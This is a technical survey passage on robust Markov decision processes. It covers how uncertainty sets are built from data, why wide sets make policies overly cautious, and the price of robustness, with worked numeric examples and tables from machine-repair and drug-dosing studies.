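*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an uncertainty set built from data is too conservative. A single action leads to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The designer's knowledge of the probabilities is equivalent to having seen the three states 10, 10 and 1 times. The smallest L1 ball around the average estimate that holds 80 percent of the plausible distributions has a radius of 0.277. The worst distribution in the ball gives the bad state a probability of 0.18, so the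 guaranteed return is 0.025. Most of that radius reflects uncertainty about how the probability divides between the first two states, which does not matter because their rewards are equal, but the adversary can use all of it to make the third state more likely. Given the data, the chance that the bad state's probability is as high as 0.18 is only about 2 percent, so the guarantee holds with about 98 percent confidence, although the designer asked for only 80. Lobo and colleagues report that the policy achieves a return of at least 0.17 with 80 percent confidence (an exact calculation gives 0.15).

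The waste increases with the number of states. With plenty of data, the plausible distributions over 20 next states form an approximately normal cloud in 19 dimensions. An ellipsoid that holds 95 percent of the cloud has to extend 5.5 standard deviations from the center in every direction. A 95 percent bound on one fixed weighted sum of the probabilities, such as the expected value of the next state, only has to be 1.6 standard deviations from the center.

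### Bayesian credible sets and RSVF

Both of Russel and Petrik's methods are Bayesian. The designer chooses a prior, a probability distribution over kernels that expresses what is known before any data arrive, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. The resulting guarantee differs slightly from the Hoeffding set's, which treats the kernel as fixed and takes the probability over the datasets that might have been collected. Here the dataset is fixed and the probability is over the kernels that might have produced it, so the guarantee depends on a reasonable prior.

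The simpler method keeps the confidence region but sets its size by simulation. For each state and action, a program draws many distributions from the posterior, uses their average as the nominal distribution, and computes each draw's L1 distance from it. The program then sets the radius so that only a fraction δ/(SA) of the draws lie outside the resulting ball, which is called a credible set. With 80 state-action pairs and δ = 0.05, that fraction is one in 1,600, so the program needs many thousands of draws to estimate the radius accurately.

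The second method, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), gives up the confidence region. The obstacle is circular, since the right set depends on the robust values and the robust values depend on the set. RSVF gets around it by trial and correction:

1. Solve the ordinary MDP for the average kernel and put its value function on a list.
2. For each state-action pair and each value function v on the list, find a threshold g that the true expected value of v at the next state exceeds with probability 1 − δ/(SA). Sorting the posterior draws by their expected value gives g.
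3. For each pair, find the smallest L1 ball that contains, for every v on the list, at least one distribution with an expected value of g or less. The center of the ball is free to move, and a linear program finds both center and radius.
4. Solve the robust MDP with these balls, which gives a new policy and new values v̂.
5. Check whether the balls are also pessimistic enough for v̂. If they are, stop and report the policy with its robust return. Otherwise, add v̂ to the list and return to step 2.

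When the list has only one value function, the ball shrinks to a single point, a pessimistic distribution that the planner treats as the true one. In the example with three rewards, that distribution could be any that gives the bad state a probability of 0.08. The ball has to grow when the value functions on the list rank different states as bad, because no single distribution is pessimistic for all of them. The loop might never end, so Russel and Petrik's program switches to credible sets after 100 rounds.

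The method has no frequentist version because it relies on v̂ being a fixed vector once the data are given. A frequentist guarantee has to allow for v̂ changing from one possible dataset to the next.

Lobo and colleagues do not construct an explicit uncertainty set. In each sweep of value iteration, their method computes an action's value under every kernel drawn from the posterior and takes a low percentile of those values, then chooses the action for which this result is highest. They prove that this update shrinks errors by the factor γ, as the ordinary update does, and that the sets it implicitly uses do not widen as the number of states grows.

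### What the experiments measured

Russel and Petrik generated datasets from known kernels and measured how far each method's guaranteed return fell below the return of the truly optimal policy. Their smallest test has one action and five possible next states, with values from 1 to 5, a prior that treats all distributions as equally likely, and a target confidence of 95 percent. Over 200 simulated datasets, credible sets gave tighter bounds than Hoeffding sets, and RSVF gave the tightest. They also counted how often each bound was too high. RSVF's bound was too high 5 percent of the time, which a 95 percent guarantee allows. The bounds from the Hoeffding and credible sets were never too high, so those methods were more cautious than the target required.

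The other tests were complete decision problems. In RiverSwim, a standard benchmark, a swimmer can drift downstream to a small reward or swim against the current toward a large one. With an uninformative prior, credible sets improved only slightly on Hoeffding sets, while RSVF improved substantially on both. In the second problem, a land manager decides in each period whether to pay to treat an invasive species, whose population has 20 levels. The prior here was informative because it came from a growth model, and this helped the credible sets. In an earlier workshop version of this test, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018) found RSVF's bounds almost twice as tight as those of credible sets.

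In both problems, however, no robust method's bound failed, so even RSVF was too cautious. The 2018 paper lists three causes: dividing δ among the pairs assumes that their errors never coincide, the balls only approximate the ideal sets, and rectangularity lets every pair be at its worst at once. Better estimates of a single pair's probabilities cannot remove the first or third cause.

These experiments measure the quality of the guarantee. A tighter guarantee does not imply a better policy, because two uncertainty sets can lead to the same actions and differ only in the return they guarantee.

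### Changing the shape of the set

An L1 ball treats changes to every state's probability equally. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, replace it with a weighted ball, Σ wᵢ|pᵢ − p̄ᵢ| ≤ ψ, where a larger weight wᵢ leaves the adversary less room to change the probability of state i. The weights determine the shape of the set and ψ determines its size (*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, 2019). Russel and colleagues start from a rough estimate of the state values and make each weight proportional to the distance between that state's value and the middle of the range of values.

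For next states with values 1 to 5, the middle is 3, so the weights are in the ratio 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, with a tiny positive number in place of the zero. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, they are about 0.63, 0.32, 0, 0.32 and 0.63, whereas equal weights would be 0.45 each. Under equal weights, the adversary's best move takes probability from the state worth 5 and gives it to the state worth 1, which lowers the expected value by 4.47 per unit of ψ. Under the new weights, no move lowers it by more than 3.16 per unit of ψ. In exchange, the set allows large errors in the probability of the middle state, which do little damage. The designer must then recompute ψ for the new shape, either by sampling from the posterior or by using a weighted version of the Hoeffding bound.

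The same analysis helps to choose between L1 and L∞. An L∞ set bounds each of the S next-state probabilities separately, so its Hoeffding bound contains no 2ˢ. With 20 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05 and n = 100, each probability may be off by up to 0.24. If only one next state is bad, the adversary can add up to 0.24 to that state's probability under the L∞ set, compared with 0.33 under the L1 set. If several are bad, the L∞ set lets it add up to 0.24 to each, so L1 may be the better choice.

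Russel and colleagues tested the weights on four problems, with 100 observed transitions for each state and action in the simulated datasets. The table shows the guaranteed return at 95 percent confidence, first with equal weights and then with optimized ones.

| Problem | Bayesian L1 | Hoeffding L1 | Hoeffding L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 2,278 → 21,591 | 490 → 655 | 490 → 7,156 |
| Invasive species | −107,348 → −7,552 | −110,656 → −89,607 | −133,427 → −42,236 |
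| Inventory | 295 → 419 | 184 → 233 | 124 → 242 |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole) | 23.9 → 26.4 | 3.5 → 24.7 | 22.9 → 26.0 |

The weights raised the guarantee in every cell, and in RiverSwim they raised it ninefold for the Bayesian set. The two unweighted Hoeffding sets give the same guarantee in RiverSwim, presumably because both led to the same safe policy. Lowering the confidence to 50 percent raised the unweighted L1 guarantee only from 490 to 498, as the 2ˢ term would suggest.

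The weighted bounds in the frequentist columns hold for weights chosen in advance, but in practice the weights come from values estimated from the data. If the same data determine ψ, the set may contain the true kernel less often than the stated 95 percent. The Bayesian column does not have this problem, because weights computed from the data are constants once the data are given.

### Conformal sets

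Research on robust optimization has faced the same problem of tuning and checking a set on the same data, and conformal prediction addresses this problem. It builds a set that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability, without assuming any particular distribution. A model predicts the outcome, and a score measures how far the actual outcome was from the prediction. The set contains every outcome whose score would be no higher than a cutoff, chosen so that most scores in a calibration sample fall at or below it. With 300 calibration points and a 90 percent target, the cutoff is the 271st smallest score. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration points and the new point would not change their joint probability.

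Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, adapt the shape of the set to the decision. They bound the set with flat faces and use half of the data to position the faces so that the best decision has the lowest worst-case cost. They use the other half only to choose the set's size. Splitting the data this way restores the guarantee, and when they skipped the split, coverage could fall below the target.

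In a simulated task with linear costs and a 90 percent coverage target, the decision-aware sets covered 89.8 percent of outcomes. Their average worst-case cost was 0.054, compared with 0.148 for an ordinary conformal box. Another method produced sets with a smaller volume but a higher worst-case cost, 0.074, so a smaller set does not necessarily give a better guarantee. However, the decision-aware sets led to worse decisions on average than the box. Their average regret, the amount by which the decisions fell short of the best possible ones, was 0.032, compared with 0.015 for the box, though the results varied widely between the 20 runs.

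All of these tests involve a single decision. For sequential problems, Chen and colleagues cite work by Patel, Rayan and Tewari that applies conformal sets to linear-quadratic regulators, which control systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Extending conformal sets to general MDPs is difficult for two reasons. First, a new policy visits different states from the policy that collected the data, which breaks exchangeability. Second, a conformal set covers the next outcome, whereas a robust MDP needs a set that covers the probabilities of outcomes. As data on a fair coin accumulate, a set around its probability of heads shrinks to a point, but a conformal set for the next toss does not, because the coin can still land on either side.

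### Errors that more data do not reduce

Every guarantee in this section assumes that the policy will face the same transition kernel that produced the data. Grand-Clément explicitly assumes a "fixed true constant transition kernel". Russel and colleagues make a similar assumption when they attribute the errors they study to small samples. Such errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so four times the data halves the uncertainty set's radius.

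If the environment changes after the data are collected, a large dataset can leave the policy more exposed than a small one. In the three-state example, the estimate of p was 0.8. If that estimate comes from 4 successes in 5 trials, a 95 percent Hoeffding interval for p has a radius of 0.61 and includes 0.3. If it comes from 8,000 successes in 10,000 trials, the radius is 0.014, and the robust policy always takes a₁ with a guaranteed return of about 3.7. If p later falls to 0.3, that policy earns 1.42. The small dataset's interval covers this change only by accident, because the sampling error it allows for happens to be as large as the change.

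A designer who expects the kernel to change has to enlarge the radius to allow for it. If the new kernel is within an L1 distance ρ of the old one for every state and action, then by the triangle inequality a radius of ψ + ρ contains the new kernel with the same probability as ψ contained the old one. With 20 states, 4 actions and ρ = 0.2, the total radius is 0.85 at n = 100 and 0.27 at n = 10,000, and it can't fall below 0.2 however much data is collected. The designer can't estimate ρ from the old data unless they span several periods, sites or machines whose differences resemble the change to come. For a policy trained in a simulator, ρ is practically the whole radius. The simulator can generate unlimited transitions, but these only improve the estimate of its own kernel.

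## Why a broad uncertainty set produces a cautious policy

Widening an uncertainty set never raises a policy's worst-case return, because the larger set contains every kernel in the smaller one and may add worse ones. A wider set leads the planner to choose more cautiously because it usually lowers the worst case most for policies that rely on something going well. If every policy's worst case fell by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same and the planner would choose as before.

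A robust planner must choose between two actions. The safe action is known to always give a reward of 6. The risky action gives 10 with an estimated probability of 0.9 and otherwise nothing, so its expected reward is 9. If the adversary can move up to m of that probability from success to failure, the worst-case expected reward of the risky action is 9 − 10m. When m exceeds 0.3, this falls below 6 and the planner switches to the safe action.

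Suppose the true success rate is 0.85. The estimate was only slightly too high, and the risky action still has an average reward of 8.5. A planner that allows for m = 0.1 takes the risky action and loses nothing. A planner that allows for m = 0.35 takes the safe action and loses 2.5 on average at every decision. The safe action would be better only if the true rate were below 0.6. The loss jumps from zero at a radius of 0.29 to the full 2.5 at a radius of 0.31. In a larger problem, the planner switches actions at different radii in different states.

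### The penalty for spread

A formula gives the amount that each action loses. Let σ be the probability that the adversary can move, also called the total variation radius, which is half the L1 radius. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the worst case over such a ball from a result of Iyengar's:

min over p of Σ p(s′)v(s′) = max over α of { Σ p̄(s′) min(v(s′), α) − σ(α − v_min) }.

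Here p̄ is the nominal distribution, v_min is the lowest value of any state, and α is a ceiling between the lowest and highest values. The right-hand side never exceeds the worst-case expectation. Lowering every value above α to α cannot raise the expectation. After that, no two values differ by more than α − v_min, so moving σ of the probability lowers the expectation by at most σ(α − v_min). Each ceiling therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case, and the highest of these bounds equals the worst case.

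In the earlier worked example, the next states have values 10, 5 and 0 and nominal probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With σ = 0.2, the best ceiling is 10, and the formula gives 7.5 − 0.2 × 10 = 5.5, as before. With σ = 0.7, the adversary can move all 0.6 of the probability away from the best state and another 0.1 away from the middle one. A ceiling of 10 then gives only 7.5 − 0.7 × 10 = 0.5, while a ceiling of 5 gives 4.5 − 0.7 × 5 = 1, which is the correct worst-case expected value.

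The worst case is the nominal expectation minus the radius times the range of values, as long as the best state still has probability for the adversary to take. Russel and colleagues use the same expression as a lower bound when they optimize the shape of their uncertainty sets.

Other distances penalize other kinds of spread. For a chi-square ball, Shi and colleagues' formula subtracts the square root of the radius times the variance of the next state's value, again with a ceiling. The variance in the example is 11.25, and a radius of 0.47 is just enough to let the adversary move 0.2 from the best state to the worst. The worst case is then 7.5 − √(0.47 × 11.25), or about 5.2. Because of the square root, quadrupling the radius only doubles the penalty, but even a radius of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.34. An action whose outcome is certain has no variance and therefore no penalty, so a chi-square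 planner avoids risk.

The total variation penalty is less selective because it depends on the lowest value of any state, including states that the action has never been seen to reach. In *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022), Kumar, Levy and colleagues prove a similar formula for every Lₚ ball, in which the penalty is γ times the radius times a measure of how much the values differ between states. Neither γ nor that measure depends on the action, so if every state and action has the same radius, the penalty is the same everywhere. It then lowers all values by a constant, and the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one.

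This result holds only for sets small enough that no perturbed probability falls below zero, so it does not contradict the claim that wide sets make policies cautious. With larger sets, the adversary runs out of good outcomes to remove, and it runs out sooner for some actions than for others. Suppose the adversary can also reduce the safe action's payoff to zero with probability m. The safe action then guarantees 6 − 6m. It loses less than the risky action because its original payoff is below 10, and the planner now switches at m = 0.75 instead of 0.3.

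Sets built from data have unequal radii, which produce caution much sooner than equal ones. The Hoeffding radius computed earlier was 0.65 for an action with 100 recorded transitions, and it would be 0.065 for one with 10,000. If the state values range over 10, the penalties are about 3.3 and 0.3 before discounting. The planner will therefore choose the rarely tried action only if its estimated value is about 3 higher, so it tends to repeat the actions taken most often in the data.

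### Robustness as regularization

Regularization, a standard technique in machine learning, subtracts a penalty from an objective to discourage extreme solutions. In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) prove that optimizing for the worst case is equivalent to regularization when the uncertainty sets are shaped like balls. A policy's worst-case values then solve an ordinary Bellman equation under the nominal model, with a penalty subtracted in each state.

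If only the rewards are uncertain, the penalty is the radius times ‖π(s)‖, the Euclidean length of the vector of action probabilities. That length is 1 for a deterministic policy and 0.71 for an even mix of two actions, so reward uncertainty favors policies that randomize. This helps explain why policies trained with an entropy bonus, which encourages randomness, are often robust. If the transitions are uncertain, the penalty is the radius times γ‖v‖‖π(s)‖, so it also depends on the values v.

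Derman and colleagues let the adversary change the next-state probabilities without requiring that they still add up to 1. Kumar and colleagues corrected the term for the values by adding that requirement, which replaces ‖v‖ with the distance between v and the nearest list of equal values. For the values 10, 5 and 0, the norm is 11.2 and the distance is 7.07. With a radius of 0.2, the corrected penalty is 1.41, the same √2 that the L2 ball subtracted in the earlier example. The difference matters when all values are high. Adding 100 to each value doesn't change which state is better or the corrected penalty, but it raises the norm to 182.

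With an s-rectangular ball, the adversary divides one budget among all the actions in a state, so the planner can reduce the adversary's effect by mixing actions. Kumar and colleagues show that the best policy mixes the actions whose nominal values exceed a threshold, and that a larger radius lowers the threshold. Suppose three actions have nominal values of 10, 9 and 4, and the set is an L1 ball. If the penalty on a deterministic choice is 0.5, the planner always takes the best action. If the penalty is 2, an even mix of the top two actions guarantees 8.5, compared with 8 for the best action alone, but lowers the nominal value by half a point. The planner becomes more cautious by spreading its choices over more actions, and would include even the third if the penalty exceeded 11.

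The equivalence also reduces computation. On a 5 × 5 grid, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds with the penalty and in 54.8 seconds by solving the minimization at every step, with the same result. However, their proof that the iteration converges requires a radius below (1 − γ)/(γ√S), where S is the number of states. For 25 states, the limit is about 0.022 at γ = 0.9 and 0.002 at γ = 0.99. The limit shrinks with a longer horizon because the penalty accumulates over more steps. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 10.

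### A shorter horizon

For one kind of set, the effect of these repeated penalties has an exact description. That set is the one whose worst case a learner can estimate from single samples: every mixture (1 − R) p̄ + R q of the nominal distribution and an arbitrary distribution q. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it a contamination set. Under it, the robust value of an action is

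r(s, a) + γ(1 − R) Σ p̄(s′)v(s′) + γR v_min.

If the worst state has value zero, as when a failure ends the task with no further reward, the last term vanishes and the update becomes the ordinary Bellman update with a discount factor of γ(1 − R) instead of γ. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) derives this result and describes the change as a shorter effective horizon. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. Setting R = 0.05 lowers the discount factor to 0.9405 and the horizon to about 17 steps.

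The policy changes in this way even if the worst state's value is not zero, because the term γR v_min is the same for every action in every state and so cannot affect the choice between them. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves that any robust MDP with a contamination set has the same optimal policy as an ordinary MDP with the reduced discount factor. A designer could therefore get the same policy by lowering γ. The paper suggests that this equivalence limits the usefulness of such sets.

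Consider a reward of 10 that takes 30 steps to reach. At γ = 0.99 it is worth 7.4 today, so an ordinary planner prefers it to an immediate reward of 2. At 0.9405 it is worth only 1.6, so the robust planner takes the 2. It would do so even if the long route were safe, because it assumes the same chance of failure at each step of every route, and longer routes have more steps.

The same mechanism can make a policy give too little weight to distant harm. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 now but causes a loss of 10 after 50 steps. At γ = 0.99 the discounted loss is 6.1, so an ordinary planner rejects the action. With the reduced discount factor the loss is less than 0.5, so the robust planner takes the action. The robust planner already assumes that the adversary may send it to the worst state at any step, so avoiding one distant loss adds little to the return it expects.

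Total variation balls flatten the values in a similar way. A ball of radius σ contains the contamination set with R = σ, so its adversary can always send that much probability to the worst state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it follows that no two states can differ in robust value by more than 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)). With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.05, the limit is 16.8, whereas the ordinary values can differ by up to 100. This flattening fits a surprising result of Shi and colleagues, who found that learning a near-optimal robust policy from a simulator takes fewer samples than learning an ordinary one once the total variation radius exceeds 1 − γ. At these settings, it takes about a fifth as many. (For chi-square sets, the robust problem can take many more.)

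### Small errors over many steps

An uncertainty radius that seems small for one step can have a large effect over a whole task. If 20 steps each succeed with probability 0.99, all of them succeed with probability 0.82. If the adversary can lower each step's probability by 0.05, the probability of completing the task drops to 0.94²⁰, or 0.29. Suppose this task is worth 10 and a two-step task with equally reliable steps is worth 6. Ignoring discounting, the nominal values are 8.2 and 5.9, but the worst-case values are 2.9 and 5.3. The robust planner therefore chooses the shorter task, which loses 2.3 in expected value if the original estimates were right.

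Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive a tight bound on the effect of such errors. They compare one policy in two models whose next-state distributions differ by at most ε in L1 distance, and track the overlap, the probability that both models assign to the same states. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap, so at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ remains after t steps. With ε = 0.1, the guaranteed overlap is 36 percent after 20 steps and less than 1 percent after 100.

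With rewards between 0 and 1 and no error in the rewards, the policy's two returns differ by at most

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the new bound is 100 − 16.8, or 83.2. An older bound, the simulation lemma, gives 495, although the return cannot exceed 100. It adds up the errors as if each step could misplace more probability, even after the two models' distributions no longer overlap. The new bound cannot be improved, because a simple example reaches it. In the first model, the system stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step. In the second, it has a 0.05 probability at each step of moving to a state with no reward, where it then stays. As with a contamination set, the error has the same effect as a smaller discount factor.

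Errors compound in this example because the system cannot recover. In the three-state example from the beginning, the system always goes back to the start after reaching the bad state, so lowering p from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces the return of action a₁ by the same proportion, from 3.79 to 2.84. A wide set therefore does the most harm in tasks where a mistake is permanent, such as when a walking robot falls and cannot get up.

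Whether the adversary should be able to lower all 20 probabilities together depends on whether the steps can fail for a shared reason. A slippery floor might lower them all, because it affects every step. But if the steps fail for unrelated reasons, and each has a 5 percent chance of having a success probability as low as 0.94, the chance that all 20 do is about one in 10²⁶. An (s,a)-rectangular set includes that combination even if nothing could cause it.

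### Worst cases that cannot occur together

Rectangularity can also combine errors that contradict each other. Suppose a vehicle has to pass two junctions, and a single unknown condition makes one easier and the other harder. It passes the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The chance of passing both is p(1 − p), which has a minimum of 0.16 at either end of the range. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose p separately at each junction, so it can pick 0.2 at the first and 0.8 at the second. The vehicle then passes each junction with probability 0.2, and the worst case falls to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

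If there is also a detour that succeeds with probability 0.1, the planner with the rectangular set takes it, because its worst case for the junctions is 0.04. But the junctions offer a chance of at least 0.16 under every value of p that the designer considers possible. The detour is therefore worse for all these values, whereas the cautious choice in the earlier examples was better in some part of the uncertainty set. The rectangular worst case also underestimates the chance of success by a larger factor on longer routes. With five such pairs of junctions, all sharing the same p, it is about a thousand times too low.

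Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, argue that this extra pessimism is likely to be severe when a few common factors drive many transitions, as happens in many applications. They propose uncertainty sets that preserve the links between those transitions.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that researchers developed weaker versions of (s,a)-rectangularity because it leads to overly conservative policies. But the s-rectangular version would not help at the two junctions, because they are different states.

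Even when the uncertainty set has all the right links, a maximin planner assumes that conditions will be as bad as possible for whichever policy it chooses. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on how the drone flies, but the planner evaluates each flight plan in the wind that is worst for that plan. One plan may look poor because of a headwind and another because of a tailwind, even though only one of these winds can occur.

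### When every policy has the same worst case

As an uncertainty set grows, the robust values of different policies move closer together and may eventually become equal. Abate and colleagues give a small example. In state s₁, which gives no reward, action a₁ leads to state s₂ with an unknown probability ξ between 0 and 0.5, and action a₂ does so with probability 2ξ. Otherwise the system stays in s₁. State s₂ gives a reward of 1 at each visit, and the system returns from it to s₁ with probability 0.5.

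In the worst case, ξ = 0, the system never leaves s₁ and every policy earns zero. All policies are therefore optimal by the maximin criterion, including the one that always takes a₁. But a₂ is better for every other value of ξ. With ξ = 0.25 and γ = 0.9, always taking a₂ earns 4.5 and always taking a₁ earns 2.9. An algorithm that maximizes only the worst-case return cannot distinguish these policies, and which one it outputs may depend on the order in which the programmer listed the actions. Abate and colleagues propose breaking such ties with a second criterion that does not lower the guarantee.

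Large sets built from little data routinely produce such ties. With ten recorded transitions for each state-action pair, the Hoeffding set in the earlier example contained every possible distribution. The adversary can then send the system to the worst state after any action, so the robust value of an action is r(s, a) + γv_min, and actions differ only in their immediate reward. In a maze where the only reward is for reaching the exit, all moves tie except those at the exit.

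Policies become hard to rank well before that point because their values are nearly tied. With a contamination set of R = 0.2, the reward of 10 that lies 30 steps away has a robust value today of about 0.009. A solver that stops when its values are accurate to 0.01 may fail to distinguish a policy that reaches the reward from one that does nothing, and a neural network that estimates values from samples is usually less accurate than that.

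If one policy guarantees a good return against any adversary, a broad set can still rank the policies, but the ranking no longer depends on the data. RiverSwim seems to be such a case. Both unweighted Hoeffding sets guaranteed 490 there, and Russel and colleagues got the same figure from a third set, based on Bernstein's inequality, at both 95 and 50 percent confidence. Once a set is wide enough to rule out swimming upstream, making it wider or somewhat narrower doesn't change the policy or its guarantee.

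### When caution is correct

A planner that simply trusts its best estimate is also biased, a problem Ou and Bi discuss as the optimizer's curse. The planner picks the action that looks best, and an action is more likely to look best if the errors in the data happen to favor it. If ten actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average. Ou and Bi add that in sequential problems the error persists through the whole planning period. A penalty for uncertainty counteracts this bias, especially for actions with little data.

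The stronger defence of caution concerns the worst case. Suppose the risky action still gives a reward of 10 on success but now gives −20 on failure. At the estimated success rate of 0.9, its average reward is 7, so an ordinary planner still prefers it to the safe action, which gives 6. If the true rate is 0.85, the average falls to 5.5 and the safe action is better, whereas in the original example the safe action earned 2.5 less than the risky one at that rate. A robust planner needs to allow for an error of only 0.034 in the estimated rate to choose the safe action. If the true rate is 0.6, the safe action is better by 8 at every decision.

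These stakes determine how likely the bad case must be for caution to be the better choice. Suppose the success rate is either 0.9 or 0.5. With the original payoffs, playing safe loses 3 in the good case and gains 1 in the bad one, so it is better only if the bad case has a probability above 75 percent. When failure brings a loss of 20, playing safe loses 1 in the good case and gains 11 in the bad one, so a probability of just over 8 percent is enough. A maximin planner plays safe in both situations because it uses no probabilities for the two cases. This is a reasonable way to guard against ruin if the designer cannot say whether the bad case has a probability of 1 percent or 50 percent. But if the designer is confident that the bad case is rare and could withstand it, playing safe loses more on average than it gains.

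## How much performance large uncertainty sets cost

The price of robustness is the nominal return that a designer gives up by using a robust policy instead of the ordinary one. Bertsimas and Sim introduced the term in robust optimization in 2004. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) applies it to chemical plants, where it means the performance that a robust design loses in the nominal scenario. If π₀ is the ordinary policy, π̂ the robust one and P̄ the nominal kernel, then

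price = R(π₀, P̄) − R(π̂, P̄),

gain = min over P in 𝒫 of R(π̂, P) − min over P in 𝒫 of R(π₀, P).

Neither number can be negative, because each policy is the best by its own criterion.

The expected return that a robust policy loses under the nominal model means little without the worst-case return it gains. In the previous section's choice between a safe and a risky action, playing safe lowers the nominal return by 3. If the adversary can move 0.35 of the probability from success to failure, playing safe raises the worst-case return by only 0.5, from 5.5 to 6. In the version where failure gives −20, playing safe lowers the nominal return by 1 and raises the worst-case return by 9.5.

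### Machine repair and drug doses

Goyal and Grand-Clement computed both quantities for two problems small enough to solve exactly. In the first, an owner decides each period whether to repair a machine that has eight levels of wear and two repair states. The machine earns 20 per period until it reaches the last level of wear, where it earns nothing. In the second, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient with five possible states of health besides death. Each period the patient is alive gives a reward of 10 for a low dose, 8 for a medium dose or 6 for a high dose, and there is no reward after death.

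The adversary can change each transition probability by at most τ, and there is also a limit on the total change. Goyal and Grand-Clement solved each problem for an s-rectangular set and for a factor-based set, which builds all transitions from a few shared distributions and so links errors in different states. They also tested the robust policies on 10,000 random kernels near the nominal one, first with linked errors and then with independent ones. The table gives every return as a percentage of the ordinary policy's nominal return.

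| Policy and test | Machine, τ = 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | Patient, τ = 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, nominal kernel | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary, worst case in s-rectangular set | 91.74 | 88.56 | 85.46 | 45.75 | 37.37 | 31.51 |
| Ordinary, worst case in factor-based set | 94.40 | 92.21 | 90.04 | 50.26 | 41.74 | 35.63 |
| S-rectangular, nominal kernel | 99.28 | 98.53 | 97.81 | 91.48 | 91.35 | 89.56 |
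| S-rectangular, worst case in its own set | 91.90 | 89.09 | 86.62 | 52.09 | 44.39 | 38.69 |
| Factor-based, nominal kernel | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.92 | 92.92 |
| Factor-based, worst case in its own set | 94.40 | 92.21 | 90.04 | 50.26 | 42.29 | 36.56 |
| S-rectangular, random linked errors | 99.20 | 98.43 | 97.69 | 90.16 | 89.51 | 87.26 |
| Factor-based, random linked errors | 99.92 | 99.89 | 99.86 | 98.66 | 91.60 | 91.26 |
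| S-rectangular, random independent errors | 97.73 | 96.64 | 95.79 | 74.52 | 70.11 | 64.94 |
| Factor-based, random independent errors | 98.46 | 97.98 | 97.55 | 82.08 | 76.57 | 73.77 |

For the machine, the s-rectangular policy's nominal return falls from 99.28 at the smallest radius to 97.81 at the largest. At the largest radius, the policy gives up 2.19 points of nominal return relative to the nominal optimum and raises the worst-case return by only 1.16 points, from 85.46 to 86.62. At the smallest radius, it gives up 0.72 points and raises the worst-case return by just 0.16. Each point of worst-case return gained therefore requires giving up 4.5 points of nominal return at the smallest radius and 1.9 at the largest.

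Suppose the true kernel is either the nominal one or the kernel in the largest uncertainty set under which the ordinary policy earns the least. Compared with the ordinary policy, the robust policy earns 2.19 less under the nominal kernel and at least 1.16 more under the worst-case kernel. If that advantage is exactly 1.16, the robust policy is better on average only when the worst-case kernel has a probability above 65 percent.

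The factor-based policy for the machine is identical to the ordinary policy at all three radii, so it neither loses nominal performance nor improves the worst case. Its worst case of 90.04 is higher than the s-rectangular policy's 86.62 only because the factor-based adversary did less damage. A fair comparison tests both policies on the same kernels. Under random independent errors at the largest radius, the ordinary policy earned 97.55 and the s-rectangular policy earned 95.79.

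The stakes are much higher for the patient because death is permanent. At the largest radius, the ordinary policy's worst case is 31.51. The s-rectangular policy raises this by 7.18 to 38.69, but loses 10.44 under the nominal model. The best robust policy therefore recovers only about 7 of the 68 points that the adversary can take from the ordinary policy, so the planner can't prevent most of the damage.

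The factor-based policy keeps more of the patient's nominal return but gains less. Its loss of nominal return jumps from zero to 7.08 between the first two radii and then stays there, which suggests that a single change of policy caused the whole loss. The gains are only 0.55 and 0.93. Goyal and Grand-Clement conclude that factor-based sets are less conservative, and their factor-based policies did earn more than the s-rectangular ones in every random test. But they did not report how the ordinary policy did in those tests for the two larger radii, so it may have beaten both robust policies. At the smallest radius, where the factor-based policy appears to be the ordinary one, it earned 82.08 under independent errors, while the s-rectangular policy earned 74.52.

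Three radii give only three points on a curve. According to Goyal and Grand-Clement, Xu and Mannor's *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006) studied the tradeoff with a parametric linear program, which tracks how the solution changes as a coefficient varies.

### Choosing the level of robustness for a bus fleet

*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) uses statistical decision theory to choose the radius, because knowing the losses and gains at each radius does not settle which one to use. The theory evaluates a whole procedure for turning data into decisions by averaging its performance, for each possible truth, over the datasets that might arise.

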